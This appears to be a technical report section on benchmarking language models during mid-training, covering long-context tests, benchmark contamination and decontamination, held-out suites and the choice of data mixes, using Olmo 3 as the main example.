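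A model can do well on one long-context task and badly on another. Yi 34B, which accepts 200K tokens, found single planted facts almost perfectly. But on one aggregation task with 128K-token inputs, more than 80% of its outputs were copied from the solved example in the prompt, which never happened with short inputs.

HELMET has seven categories, most of them based on realistic uses:

- answering questions from retrieved passages
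- answering with citations
- ranking passages by relevance
- learning a classification task from many examples in the prompt
- answering questions about a book or film script
- summarising novels or legal documents
- synthetic recall, which means finding planted facts

Most prompts include two solved examples, so base models can attempt at least some of the tasks. For books and summaries, the examples contain a placeholder instead of the full document, which would take up too much of the context.

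MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) uses a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, such as asking repeatedly for a poem about the same animal. The model has to reproduce one particular reply, for example the second poem. This mainly tests retrieval, but the model must also keep track of order. LongBench v2 has about 500 multiple-choice questions on real material, including documents, conversations, tables and code repositories. Many of the questions require combining information from different places. Base models can answer by letter, but some inputs are far longer than most checkpoints accept.

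Peng and colleagues studied links between long-context and agent skills, and ran MRCR and LongBench v2 after fine-tuning. The model mid-trained on retrieval exercises scored highest on MRCR, with 21.6 against 19.9 for the one trained on multi-document exercises. The multi-document model scored higher on LongBench v2, with 32.6 against 32.1, but the difference amounts to only two or three questions.

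Tu and colleagues also list LongEval in their long-context domain, but the paper they cite for it is about writing long texts, not reading them. They may have meant an older test with the same name, in which a model must retrieve a topic or a line from a long input. They class the whole domain as reasoning, although most of RULER's tasks are retrieval.

### Synthetic tasks or realistic ones

Synthetic tasks are easy to produce, and testers can change the length without changing the question. A script can check the answers, and random numbers prevent a model from answering from memory. But a model that scores well on these tasks may not do well in real use. Hsieh and colleagues recommend RULER as a convenient check and prefer more realistic tests where available.

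Yen and colleagues compared synthetic and realistic tasks on 35 finished models at a context length of 128K tokens. The average score on RULER, a synthetic benchmark, had a rank correlation below 0.85 with every category of realistic task. The simplest retrieval test, with one planted fact, had no correlation above 0.8, partly because most models scored close to either 100 or zero. These correlations are still substantial, but RULER may be less reliable at ranking candidates from a single mid-training project, because they are more alike.

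Realistic tasks are harder to score. Many benchmarks grade summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference. On summaries of novels with 128K tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o had almost the same ROUGE scores, 17.3 and 17.0. When Yen and colleagues had a language model check the individual claims in each summary, the scores were 15.3 and 32.9. This method separates the models much better, but it takes more compute and depends on the grading model.

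Input length can also make scores on realistic tasks misleading. Llama 3.1 8B's score on questions about books and scripts rose from 25.2 at 8K tokens to 43.2 at 128K. This doesn't mean the model reads long texts better than short ones, because the tester makes an 8K input by cutting off the rest of the text, which may contain the answer.

Some tasks also require a model to follow detailed instructions, such as putting passage numbers at the end of each sentence as citations, so a base model may fail because of the format. For quick tests during development, Yen and colleagues recommend questions with retrieved passages. The tester fills the context with passages that are related to the question but don't contain the answer. The length is easy to adjust and the answers are easy to score, and the scores correlate better with results on other realistic tasks than scores on synthetic tasks do.

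### How Olmo 3's developers used both

Ettinger and colleagues used RULER to make decisions during context extension and kept HELMET as a held-out suite for the final checkpoints. The two suites overlap because three of the four tests in HELMET's synthetic recall category come from RULER. If all seven categories count equally, the shared tests make up about a tenth of the HELMET score. Ettinger and colleagues consider the overlap a minor problem because the shared tasks are easy for models.

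These are their results for six base models, with 65K standing for 65,536 tokens:

| Base model | RULER, 4K | RULER, 65K | HELMET, 8K | HELMET, 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.56 | 86.88 | 45.00 | 40.18 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 95.31 | 85.13 | 41.78 | 41.48 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 94.89 | 67.96 | 45.66 | 36.80 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.98 | 67.62 | 43.19 | 35.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.63 | 67.30 | 49.26 | 30.47 |
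| Apertus 8B | 90.47 | 59.89 | 46.09 | 35.12 |

At 65K, Olmo 3, Granite and Qwen are within 0.7 points of each other on RULER, but Qwen is more than five points behind the other two on HELMET. Apertus also beats Qwen on HELMET, despite a much lower RULER score. Qwen's weakness on HELMET appears only at this longest input length. At 32K, it leads Olmo 3 on both benchmarks, by 87.26 to 78.79 on RULER and 42.99 to 41.15 on HELMET.

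#### Training on counting tasks

Ettinger and colleagues also added synthetic exercises to their long documents. One type, named CWE after RULER's common-word task, involves counting how often certain words occur in a section. The other involves writing about a recurring term, in forms such as a summary, quiz or debate, using snippets from across a section. In the 50-billion-token mix for the smaller model, 3.9% of the tokens came from documents with counting exercises and 12.2% from documents with writing exercises.

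The exercises improved RULER scores compared with natural documents alone. But two of RULER's 13 tasks involve finding the most frequent words, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions. If the exercises raised the scores on those two tasks by 30 points each and changed nothing else, the RULER average would rise by 4.6 points. RULER is therefore a weaker guide to whether these exercises improve long-context ability in general. It is still useful for other comparisons, such as between methods of encoding word positions, as long as every candidate trains on the same data.

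At 65K tokens, Olmo 3 trails Llama 3.1 8B by 18.9 points on RULER but by only 3.4 on HELMET, so the final HELMET results give no sign that Olmo 3 is good only at RULER. The HELMET results don't establish how much the counting exercises helped, because that would require scores for models trained with and without them. A simpler partial check would be to report RULER scores that exclude its two aggregation tasks.

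### Choosing a learning rate with RULER

In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used RULER to choose a training setting. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 design at a context of 8K, then mid-trained it at 64K on ten billion tokens from Olmo 3's long-context mix. They tried five peak learning rates at the batch size they eventually chose. The table shows average scores at 64K, along with scores for two of the categories included in each average.

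| Peak learning rate | RULER | RULER retrieval | RULER aggregation | HELMET | HELMET synthetic recall | HELMET retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 21.4 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 44.5 |
| 0.0005 | 52.6 | 68.7 | 21.6 | 38.4 | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| 0.001 | 57.0 | 73.5 | 28.4 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 44.5 |
| 0.0015 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 27.3 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| 0.003 | 53.7 | 68.9 | 22.6 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 44.8 |

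Wang and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.001 because it had the highest RULER score, 57.0, compared with 51.9 for the lowest rate, which was the rate at the end of pre-training. A rate of 0.0015 scored highest on HELMET. With one run per setting, the one-point differences in score between these two rates could easily be chance.

The higher learning rate raised the RULER score by 5.1 points. Retrieval, which accounts for eight of the 13 tasks, contributed 4.0 points and aggregation 1.1, while changes on the other tasks cancelled out. The HELMET score rose by 1.3 points, nearly all from synthetic recall, where the two benchmarks overlap. HELMET scores on retrieved passages didn't change, and those on long documents fell from 30.0 to 29.0. The higher learning rate clearly helped the model find planted facts, but there is little evidence that it helped with realistic texts.

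The recall scores here were well below 50, so the shared tasks are not easy for every model. The overlap therefore matters more for small models at long lengths than Ettinger and colleagues' explanation suggests.

A model can do well on some long-input tests without using the whole input. Before mid-training at 64K, the model had never trained on more than 8K tokens at once, yet at 64K it scored 69.0 on learning from many examples, compared with only 6.9 on synthetic recall. Presumably the nearest few thousand tokens contained enough examples to learn most of the classification task. Mid-training at the chosen rate raised the many-example score to 75.8, so a good score in this category is weak evidence that a model can use distant text.

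### The cost to short tasks

Training on long documents can weaken a model's other abilities. In early trials with ten billion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues found that a mix with 66% long text lowered the average score on a selection of short tasks by 2.5 points, while a mix with 34% lowered it by 0.8. They chose the 34% mix, with short text from the mid-training data.

Even so, the mathematics average of Olmo 3 32B fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during long-context extension. Its code average stayed at 39.7, generative question answering rose by 0.3 points, and multiple choice in STEM subjects fell by 1.3 points. Within mathematics, the MATH score fell by 4.0 points, while the average of the two word-problem tests fell by about 10.5 points, from roughly 81 to 71. The smaller Olmo 3 model showed the same pattern.

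The fall looks larger because it is measured from the 69.7 scored by a checkpoint that averages the weights of two mid-training runs, which scored 66.8 and 65.4 separately. The extended model scored 5.4 and 4.0 points below those runs. Further training may have undone some of the benefit of averaging, although the extended model is also an average of three checkpoints. Extending one of the single runs in the same way would show how much of the loss comes from the long-context stage.

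In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the average on short tasks rose from 27.9 to 46.3 during training at 64K. But their model had gone straight from pre-training to the long-context mix, so the mid-training data was new to it, and gains from that data could easily outweigh any harm from the long documents. Some scores still fell, including HellaSwag (from 62.8 to 60.4) and Jeopardy (from 32.7 to 30.1). A developer would need a second run on the same data, cut into 8K pieces, to isolate the effect of a longer context.

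## Leaked questions and training to the test

Olmo 3's counting exercises may have raised its RULER score by more than its long-context ability, and similar doubts arise in every domain. Three practices can raise a score without an equal gain in ability:

- Leaking test items: benchmark questions or answers enter the training data, and the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination.
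- Training on the task format: the model practises new questions of the kind the benchmark asks. For example, Ettinger and colleagues had a language model write questions about Wikipedia passages, under rules inspired by the instructions for people who write reading-comprehension tests. In a trial, this data raised the average for generative question answering by nearly two points, mainly through DROP, SQuAD and CoQA.
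- Choosing data by benchmark: the developer keeps a data source because it raises a named score. The data need not look like the test, but the choice favours whatever suits that test, including sources that did well by luck.

Deliberately training on test questions is cheating on any view, and an accidental leak makes the score just as unreliable. Researchers disagree about format practice and selection by benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, group both under "training on the test task" and say that this is "not a malpractice". They expect developers to use what they know about the tests, and would rather correct for it than forbid it. On a stricter view, a benchmark score should predict how a model will do on problems nobody specially prepared it for, so format practice and selection, though they break no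 rule, also make the score a worse predictor.

### Why mid-training is exposed

Mid-training data contains many questions and answers, some of which come from benchmarks. Flan, a collection of instruction data that supplied 5% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens, consists of existing datasets inserted into templates. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their candidate data, they found complete validation and test sets as well as isolated questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on French and English models, found that some quality filters increase the share of leaked items, perhaps because exam questions look like good educational text.

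Models also retain data best when they see it late in training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), researchers trained a small model on benchmark questions and then on other text. The accuracy gain from the leak had fallen by 87% after 13% of the remaining training, and it eventually disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports substantial forgetting. Accuracy remained significantly higher on questions that had appeared 144 times, but the researchers suspect that these questions differed from the others in some other way.

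When benchmark questions leak into mid-training data, little training remains for their effect to fade. After mid-training, the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on only 50 billion more tokens before post-training. Two thirds of those tokens came from the mid-training mix, so the model could have been trained on the same leaked questions again. Ettinger and colleagues therefore concentrated their decontamination, the removal of benchmark material from training data, on mid-training and context extension.

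Some recent base models can recite most of a test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models benchmark questions and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, including a typo, and 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. This test can't show at which stage of training the questions leaked.

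The researchers then marked every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. But most of that fall comes from the penalty. On GSM8K, the score fell from 91.21 to 17.21, but the penalty capped the score at 19.9. ERNIE therefore solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited, compared with 92% of those it had. It also solved all six HumanEval problems it had not recited. It may have memorised some questions without reciting them, so its true ability is uncertain, but the adjusted score almost certainly understates it.

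### Searching for leaked questions

Most decontamination tools look for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Ettinger and colleagues built decon, which first indexes every n-gram in the benchmarks and then searches the training data in two phases.

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 47. How many rolls are left?", and a training document contains a copy with "cook" instead of "baker". The question has 15 three-word n-grams. In the detection phase, the tool saves time by checking the document's n-grams only at regular intervals. It checks "trays with 12", which the index links to the baker question. In the expansion phase, the tool moves outwards in both directions and counts other n-grams from the question. It tolerates a limited number of misses, so that small edits do not hide a copy. Here the changed word affects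 two n-grams, and the other 13 match.

The tool gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones:

overlap = weight of the matching n-grams ÷ weight of all n-grams in the question

With equal weights, the overlap is 13 ÷ 15, or 0.87. The answer, 25, also appears beside the copy. By default, the question counts for 75% of the score and the answer for 25%, so the total is 0.75 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.90. The tool also adjusts for length, because a short match is weaker evidence. It removes the document if the final score exceeds a threshold, which the team tuned by reading many examples.

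The first version failed on SQuAD because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP because DROP asks short questions about a passage. A question such as "How long was the longest field goal?" has few n-grams and would fit hundreds of match reports. A matching passage alone is also weak evidence of a leak, since the passage may come from an ordinary web page. The team therefore changed the tool to score the question, answer and passage separately, with most of the weight on the question. For multiple-choice tests, they matched the full text of the answer instead of its letter.

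This method misses paraphrases. "Six trays of a dozen rolls come out of the oven, and customers buy 47. What remains?" shares no three-word sequence with the baker question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such cases in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier data. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test question. Every problem in MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, had at least one such duplicate. When they ran Olmo 3's decontamination method on the duplicates, it removed 0.10% of those for MBPP and 5.83% of those for CodeForces, a set of contest problems.

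Some of these duplicates are not leaks in the ordinary sense. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the mid-training data contains a function that does this by a different method. Any good collection of Python code would include this exercise. The MBPP result therefore reflects both how common the benchmark's tasks are and the limits of n-gram matching.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that reworded questions from the science benchmark GPQA entered the training data of the model Soofi S. The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout annealing but saw no sudden jump, because the diluted copies raised the score slowly, as real learning would. They now check every dataset against a list of permitted parts and screen the final mix for shared n-grams. The list is the better protection, since n-gram screening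 could miss reworded questions.

Developers can use a language model to check whether two problems are equivalent, but only for a limited number of pairs. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines n-gram-style matching with a semantic assessment to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks, or about five million pairs. Olmo 3's mid-training mix has 236 million documents, so a developer would first have to narrow the search to a tiny share of them.

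### Training with and without the leaks

To measure the effect of decontamination, Ettinger and colleagues compared two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each, one with the cleaned data and one with the original versions. Removing the benchmark material substantially lowered the scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva MATH. Scores on DeepSeek LeetCode stayed near zero in both runs, presumably because the problems were too hard for the model even with leaked copies in the training data. The multiple-choice version of SQuAD was saturated in both runs.

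GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model scored higher without the leaked copies. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to a mismatch in format. A model that memorises a question and its answer in one layout may not recall them when the test uses another. This explains why the leak gave no advantage, but explaining why it did harm requires the further assumption that the copies taught the model a way of answering that suited the test less well. The difference could also be chance, since the experiment compares only one pair of runs.

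The lower scores on other benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because the team removed training questions as well as test questions, since it uses training questions to enlarge some of its tests. For DROP, the tool removed more than 60,000 training examples, mostly legitimate practice in answering questions about a passage. The DROP score may have fallen because the model could no longer recall answers or because it had less practice. A third run that removed only the questions used for testing would separate the two effects.

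### TinyMATH

Ettinger and colleagues had a language model write 100 new problems for each of MATH's 7,500 training problems, with solutions in Python and conversations about the solutions. The resulting dataset, TinyMATH, has 1.14 billion tokens. In a trial on equal parts of TinyMATH and web text, the MATH score rose by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9.

These gains are measured from the model's scores before the trial, so annealing may account for part of them. That part is probably small, because a similar trial with five billion tokens of ordinary mathematical web pages raised the MATH score by only about 3.5 points.

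There is a good case that TinyMATH is legitimate teaching. It starts from problems published for training, and knowing the answer to one doesn't help with another that has different numbers, so the model has to learn methods. Pupils prepare for exams with past papers in much the same way. The rise in the model's GSM8K score also suggests that it learned something that applies beyond competition problems.

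The objection is that MATH becomes a worse measure. Its training and test problems are of the same kinds, so 750,000 variations probably cover most of the test's material. Some may differ from a test problem only in wording. A high score shows that the model has learned MATH's types of problem, but is a weaker guide to how it would handle unfamiliar ones. TinyMATH raised the MATH score by 11.4 points per billion tokens, compared with 4.3 for CraneMath, the rewritten mathematical web pages. Small datasets tend to show larger gains per token, but the MMLU score fell after training on TinyMATH, which also suggests narrow practice.

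Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much such practice helps on other problems. They fine-tuned a finished Olmo 3 model on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but scores on TrueDetective, a related test, barely changed. This is weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer, because the model's TrueDetective score was already close to chance. Fine-tuning on reworked MBPP problems raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points and the HumanEval score by 11.7, so practice for one test can help on another.

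Training Olmo 3 on TinyMATH is reasonable, but it makes MATH unsuitable for comparing Olmo 3 with a model that wasn't trained on similar data.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose making such comparisons fairer by fine-tuning every model on the same task before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

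They tested 56 base models and estimated how much better the newer ones were for the same amount of training compute:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is the training compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. The slope α measures how fast accuracy rises with log C after that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to less than a point.

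A further experiment suggests that, on MMLU, the newer models had mainly become better at answering by letter. Ranking full answers by probability instead almost eliminated their lead, without any fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead when full answers were ranked, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when they had to choose a letter. Memorised test questions would not easily explain this pattern.

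The GSM8K result is more ambiguous. If newer models had learned more arithmetic, and 600,000 problems taught the older models the same arithmetic, the scores would converge even though the original lead was real. Convergence after equal fine-tuning therefore does not establish that the skills behind the lead were superficial. Testing after equal fine-tuning is still useful for a base model that will go through post-training anyway, because it measures what the model can do after a given amount of practice.

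### Held-out suites

A held-out suite is a set of benchmarks that a team doesn't use to make any decisions and runs only at the end. Ettinger and colleagues held out MMLU-Pro for knowledge, DeepMind Math for mathematics, LBPP for Python programming and BBH for a broad range of unfamiliar tasks.

Such a suite can reveal choices that improved scores only on the development tests, including those that did so by chance. Suppose a team compares twenty equally good data mixes on a benchmark whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The winning mix will score about 1.9 points above its true level on average. On a benchmark that played no part in the choice and has independent noise, it will score at its true level on average.

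The larger Olmo 3 base model gives different results in mathematics and coding:

| Base model | Mathematics, development | DeepMind Math, held out | Code, development | LBPP, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 29.6 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.2 | 30.4 | 41.6 | 17.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 59.5 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |

Olmo 3 and Llama are level on the development tests in mathematics, but Llama leads by 10.7 points on DeepMind Math, the held-out test. As with the smaller Olmo 3 model, this may mean that the data fitted the development tests too closely, but one held-out test per domain is too little evidence to be sure. The coding results show no sign of this, since Olmo 3's lead over Llama grows from 3.4 points on the development tests to 10.0 on the held-out test.

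A held-out benchmark loses its value once a team acts on the results. Developers who see that their model did badly on DeepMind Math will look for data to improve it, and the next model's score will reflect that effort. Repeated testing also reveals information about a benchmark, even to developers who can't see the questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) mentions an attack that exploited this to climb a public leaderboard.

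Two of Olmo 3's held-out tests had already lost some of their independence. MMLU-Pro and BBH were in OLMo 2's test suite, and Olmo 3's mid-training reused some of OLMo 2's data. BBH is also in the suite for finished models, which the team ran on fine-tuned versions of models trained on candidate mixes, so it may have indirectly influenced their choices. LBPP and DeepMind Math were new to the base suite. To keep its held-out tests independent, a team has to add new ones with each generation, and it then has no earlier scores to compare against unless it reruns its old models.

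## How scores decide what a model is trained on

Choosing training data by benchmark scores makes the benchmark a weaker measure of ability, but developers have few other ways to choose among dozens of candidate datasets. Olmo 3's developers tested most candidates twice, once in a microanneal, which is a short trial of a single source, and once in an integration test, which is a full-length mid-training run on a complete mix.

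### Testing one source

In a standard microanneal, Ettinger and colleagues combine five billion tokens from the candidate source with five billion tokens of web text. They train a checkpoint on this mix while lowering the learning rate, then compare the result with a checkpoint trained the same way on ten billion tokens of web text alone.

The web-only run matters because annealing alone raises some scores. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, annealed a model on 50 billion tokens of its old pre-training mix. Without new data, the model's average on a group of multiple-choice tests rose by 4.4 points and its MMLU score by 2.0. Its score on a sample of GSM8K fell by 1.5 points, so the web-only run matters less for mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues compared their mathematics sources with the checkpoint from before the trial.

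Llama 3's developers had already used short annealing runs to judge new datasets. Walsh and colleagues made the trials much smaller and called them microanneals. Their 19 trials used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each would use. The table shows some of the results. The GSM8K scores come from the only 200 questions the team allowed itself to use for choosing data.

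| Data added to web text | Tokens in the trial | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the trial) | – | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Mathematics, 35% of the tokens | 0.58 billion | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| The same mathematics, 12% of the tokens | 1.72 billion | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Two copies of the mathematics | 0.80 billion | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Four copies of the mathematics | 1.57 billion | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| TinyGSM word problems, answers as code | 3.17 billion | 60.4 | 25.0 |
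| TinyGSM rewritten in ordinary language | 6.40 billion | 61.4 | 65.5 |

With 200 questions, the standard error of a score near 65% is 3.4 points. Walsh and colleagues conclude that some repetition helps, but two copies beat one by only five questions, or 2.5 points, which is weak evidence. The TinyGSM result is much clearer. The model trained on the rewritten version answered 81 more questions correctly than the one trained on the original. The trial of the rewritten version was twice as long, but the original produced no gain, so length is unlikely to explain the gap.

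In the two trials with different shares of mathematics, diluting the same 200 million mathematical tokens with more web text made little difference. This suggests that microanneal results can carry over to a more varied mix, which matters because a source makes up half of the tokens in a standard microanneal but perhaps a twentieth of the final mix.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 mathematics sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. At ten billion tokens each, the 80 trials would have used as much training as eight full mid-training runs. Some trials tested replacements for datasets with restrictive licences. The team rewrote one collection of mathematical web pages with a different language model, and the new version raised MATH scores by 8.0 points and GSM8K scores by 13.0, compared with 7.0 and 13.3 for the original. CraneCode, the replacement for a code dataset, raised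 HumanEval scores by about half as much as the original, but the team used it anyway. In other trials, four of five synthetic subsets of Nemotron, a large web dataset, did worse than natural text, and the team kept only the subset made of questions and answers.

### One source, several scores

A single trial often gives conflicting results. One example is the microanneal of Reddit-to-Flashcards, the collection of multiple-choice questions based on Reddit discussions:

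| Benchmark | Web text only | Half Reddit questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.6 | 58.8 | +3.2 |
| ARC | 78.1 | 80.7 | +2.6 |
| Generative question answering | 53.4 | 52.5 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 21.2 | −1.2 |
| MATH | 6.1 | 4.5 | −1.6 |
| MBPP in other programming languages | 9.6 | 11.2 | +1.6 |
| HumanEval | 16.0 | 14.5 | −1.5 |

The MMLU gain is more than five times the standard error of the difference, and the ARC score also rose. The fall on GSM8K may be noise, because with 1,319 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The fall on HumanEval is two or three problems. The fall on MATH is more worrying because, if the team used all 5,000 test problems, sampling error on the difference is only about 0.5 points, too small for the choice of questions to explain the fall.

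Variation between runs might explain a one-point fall. Ettinger and colleagues also ran a web-only trial of five billion tokens as a baseline for their reasoning data. It scored 55.2 on MMLU, close to the longer web-only trial's 55.6, but only 18.4 on GSM8K, compared with 22.4, and 7.9 on HumanEval, compared with 16.0. The different lengths may account for part of these gaps, and the trials may have started from different checkpoints. Still, scores can differ this much without any new mathematics or code, so a one-point fall is a poor reason to reject a dataset.

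*olmo-eval* (2026), a testing tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports a minimum detectable effect with each score, which is the smallest difference that a test can reliably distinguish from noise. A common convention sets it at 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which gives a test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For the two GSM8K scores above, treated as independent, that is 4.5 points, so the Reddit trial could easily have missed a real loss of two or three points. The tool also compares two checkpoints question by question, which can lower the minimum detectable effect without adding questions.

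The team included Reddit-to-Flashcards in the final mix, at 5.9% of the tokens. That was a reasonable decision even if the data slightly weakens the model's mathematics, because the mix also contains 19 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics. But a microanneal cannot show how the two datasets would work together.

### Testing the whole mix

The effects of data sources don't simply add up. Walsh and colleagues showed this with four mixes of 50 billion tokens each. A mix based on filtered web text scored 28.5 on the GSM8K sample. A version with instruction data scored 17.5 points higher, at 46.0, and a version with mathematics scored 23.5 points higher, at 52.0. If these gains added up, a mix with both would have scored 69.5, but it scored 46.5. The versions also differed in other ways, such as how much code they contained, but a likely reason for the shortfall is that instructions and mathematics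 both taught the model to write out an answer step by step, which it needed to learn only once.

Integration tests measure the combined effect directly. When enough new sources had done well in microanneals, Ettinger and colleagues added them to the current mix and ran the full 100 billion tokens. They also briefly fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains carried over to post-training. They went through five rounds and published the scores of three:

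| Mix | STEM multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Generative question answering | Mathematics | Code | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 47.4 | 23.4 | 28.4 |
| Round 3 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 24.4 | 31.9 |
| Round 5 | 65.3 | 76.1 | 70.8 | 57.1 | 27.7 | 29.4 |

Most scores rose from round to round, and mathematics gained 8.4 points between rounds 3 and 5. The true improvement may be larger, because the team removed benchmark questions from the data only for round 5. But infilling fell by 2.5 points between the same two rounds.

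Scores from different sets of integration tests are not comparable. The round 5 mix scored 27.7 on code in one comparison and 31.2 in another by the same team. The team developed the mixes while pre-training was still under way, so the higher score probably comes from starting at a later checkpoint. The 3.5-point difference is almost as large as the improvement in code from round 1 to round 5.

An integration test can also show what a group of sources contributes. Ettinger and colleagues ran the round 3 mix with and without its instructions and worked reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised all six scores, by 5.6 points in mathematics and by 1.1 to 2.7 points elsewhere, so the team could add the whole group without lowering the score in any domain. In a microanneal, reasoning data had lowered scores on both MMLU and generative question answering. The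 integration test doesn't show that this harm disappears in a larger mix, because the instructions included Flan, which helps with question answering.

### When one domain gains and another loses

Once a mix contains good data for every domain, giving one domain a larger share leaves less for the others. Ettinger and colleagues measured this trade-off with two deliberately lopsided mixes of 100 billion tokens. One had extra web text, question-answering data and instruction data, but no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The other had extra mathematics, code and reasoning and kept some web text, but had no question-answering or instruction data.

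| Mix | STEM multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Generative question answering | Mathematics | Code | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| Final mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 |

The final mix is an easy choice over the question-answering mix, because it scores at most 0.7 points lower in any domain and 19 to 32 points higher in mathematics, code and infilling. The scores alone do not determine whether it is better than the mathematics-and-code mix, which scores 3.5 points higher in mathematics, 4.4 in code and 6.0 in infilling, but 3.9, 7.8 and 7.2 points lower in the three question-answering domains.

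#### Weighted averages

The usual solution is to combine the domain scores into one number:

overall score = Σ(weight × domain score) ÷ Σ weights

With equal weights, the final mix averages 56.2 and the mathematics-and-code mix 55.4. If mathematics, code and infilling count double, the mathematics-and-code mix leads by 51.8 to 50.8. The two mixes tie when each of those three domains has about 1.36 times the weight of each other domain. Ettinger and colleagues don't report these averages, which are calculated here from their scores.

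How much weight to give each score is a judgement about what the model is for, so more accurate testing would not settle it. A company could sensibly accept a seven-point loss in question answering for a programming assistant but refuse it for a general assistant. Microsoft AI makes its judgement explicit by giving coding half the weight in its combined score.

Weighting domains equally is a judgement too, because the result depends on how the developer groups the benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues split multiple choice by hand into STEM and other subjects, so it counts for two of the six domains in the average. Leaving out infilling would widen the final mix's lead from 0.8 to 2.2 points. Treating multiple choice as one domain would instead put the mathematics-and-code mix ahead, by 53.2 to 53.0, so the average alone cannot settle the choice between them.

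A single overall score also lets a developer automate the choice of data proportions. For Olmo 3's pre-training data, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on three billion tokens mixed in different proportions. For each test, they fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the proportions, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. The method uses about five models per category of data, or 120 for the 24 topics the team sorted web pages into. Training all 120 takes about a sixth of the computation needed for one microanneal of a seven-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens.

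On models with one billion parameters, the optimised mix of web topics improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte. Thirteen of the 54 tasks got worse, though none by more than 0.035. The average weights every task equally, so a domain with many tasks has more influence. The optimised proportions helped only in pre-training. For the web text in mid-training, they brought no improvement over natural proportions, and the team dropped them.

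#### Floors

An average lets a large gain in one domain make up for a loss in another. A developer who doesn't want that can set a minimum score for general ability and choose the mix with the best mathematics and code scores among those that meet it. Suppose every question-answering score must be within one point of the best in the table. The final mix qualifies, but the mathematics-and-code mix does not. With a tolerance of nine points, both qualify and the mathematics-and-code mix wins. Choosing the tolerance is therefore the same kind of judgement as choosing the weights, but a tolerance is easier to explain to someone who will use the model. However, a small random fall in a score can disqualify a good mix, so the tolerance has to be wider than the noise.

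Walsh and colleagues similarly monitored MMLU during their mathematics trials to check that the model stayed good at knowledge tasks, although they give no minimum score. MMLU never fell below its starting score of 59.8, but that is a lenient standard. Annealing on the old pre-training mix had raised it to 61.8, so a model that ended a trial at 60.1 might have scored higher without the mathematics. The annealing run was much longer than the trials, however, so measuring any loss from the mathematics would require a web-only run of the same length as the trials.

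#### Merging

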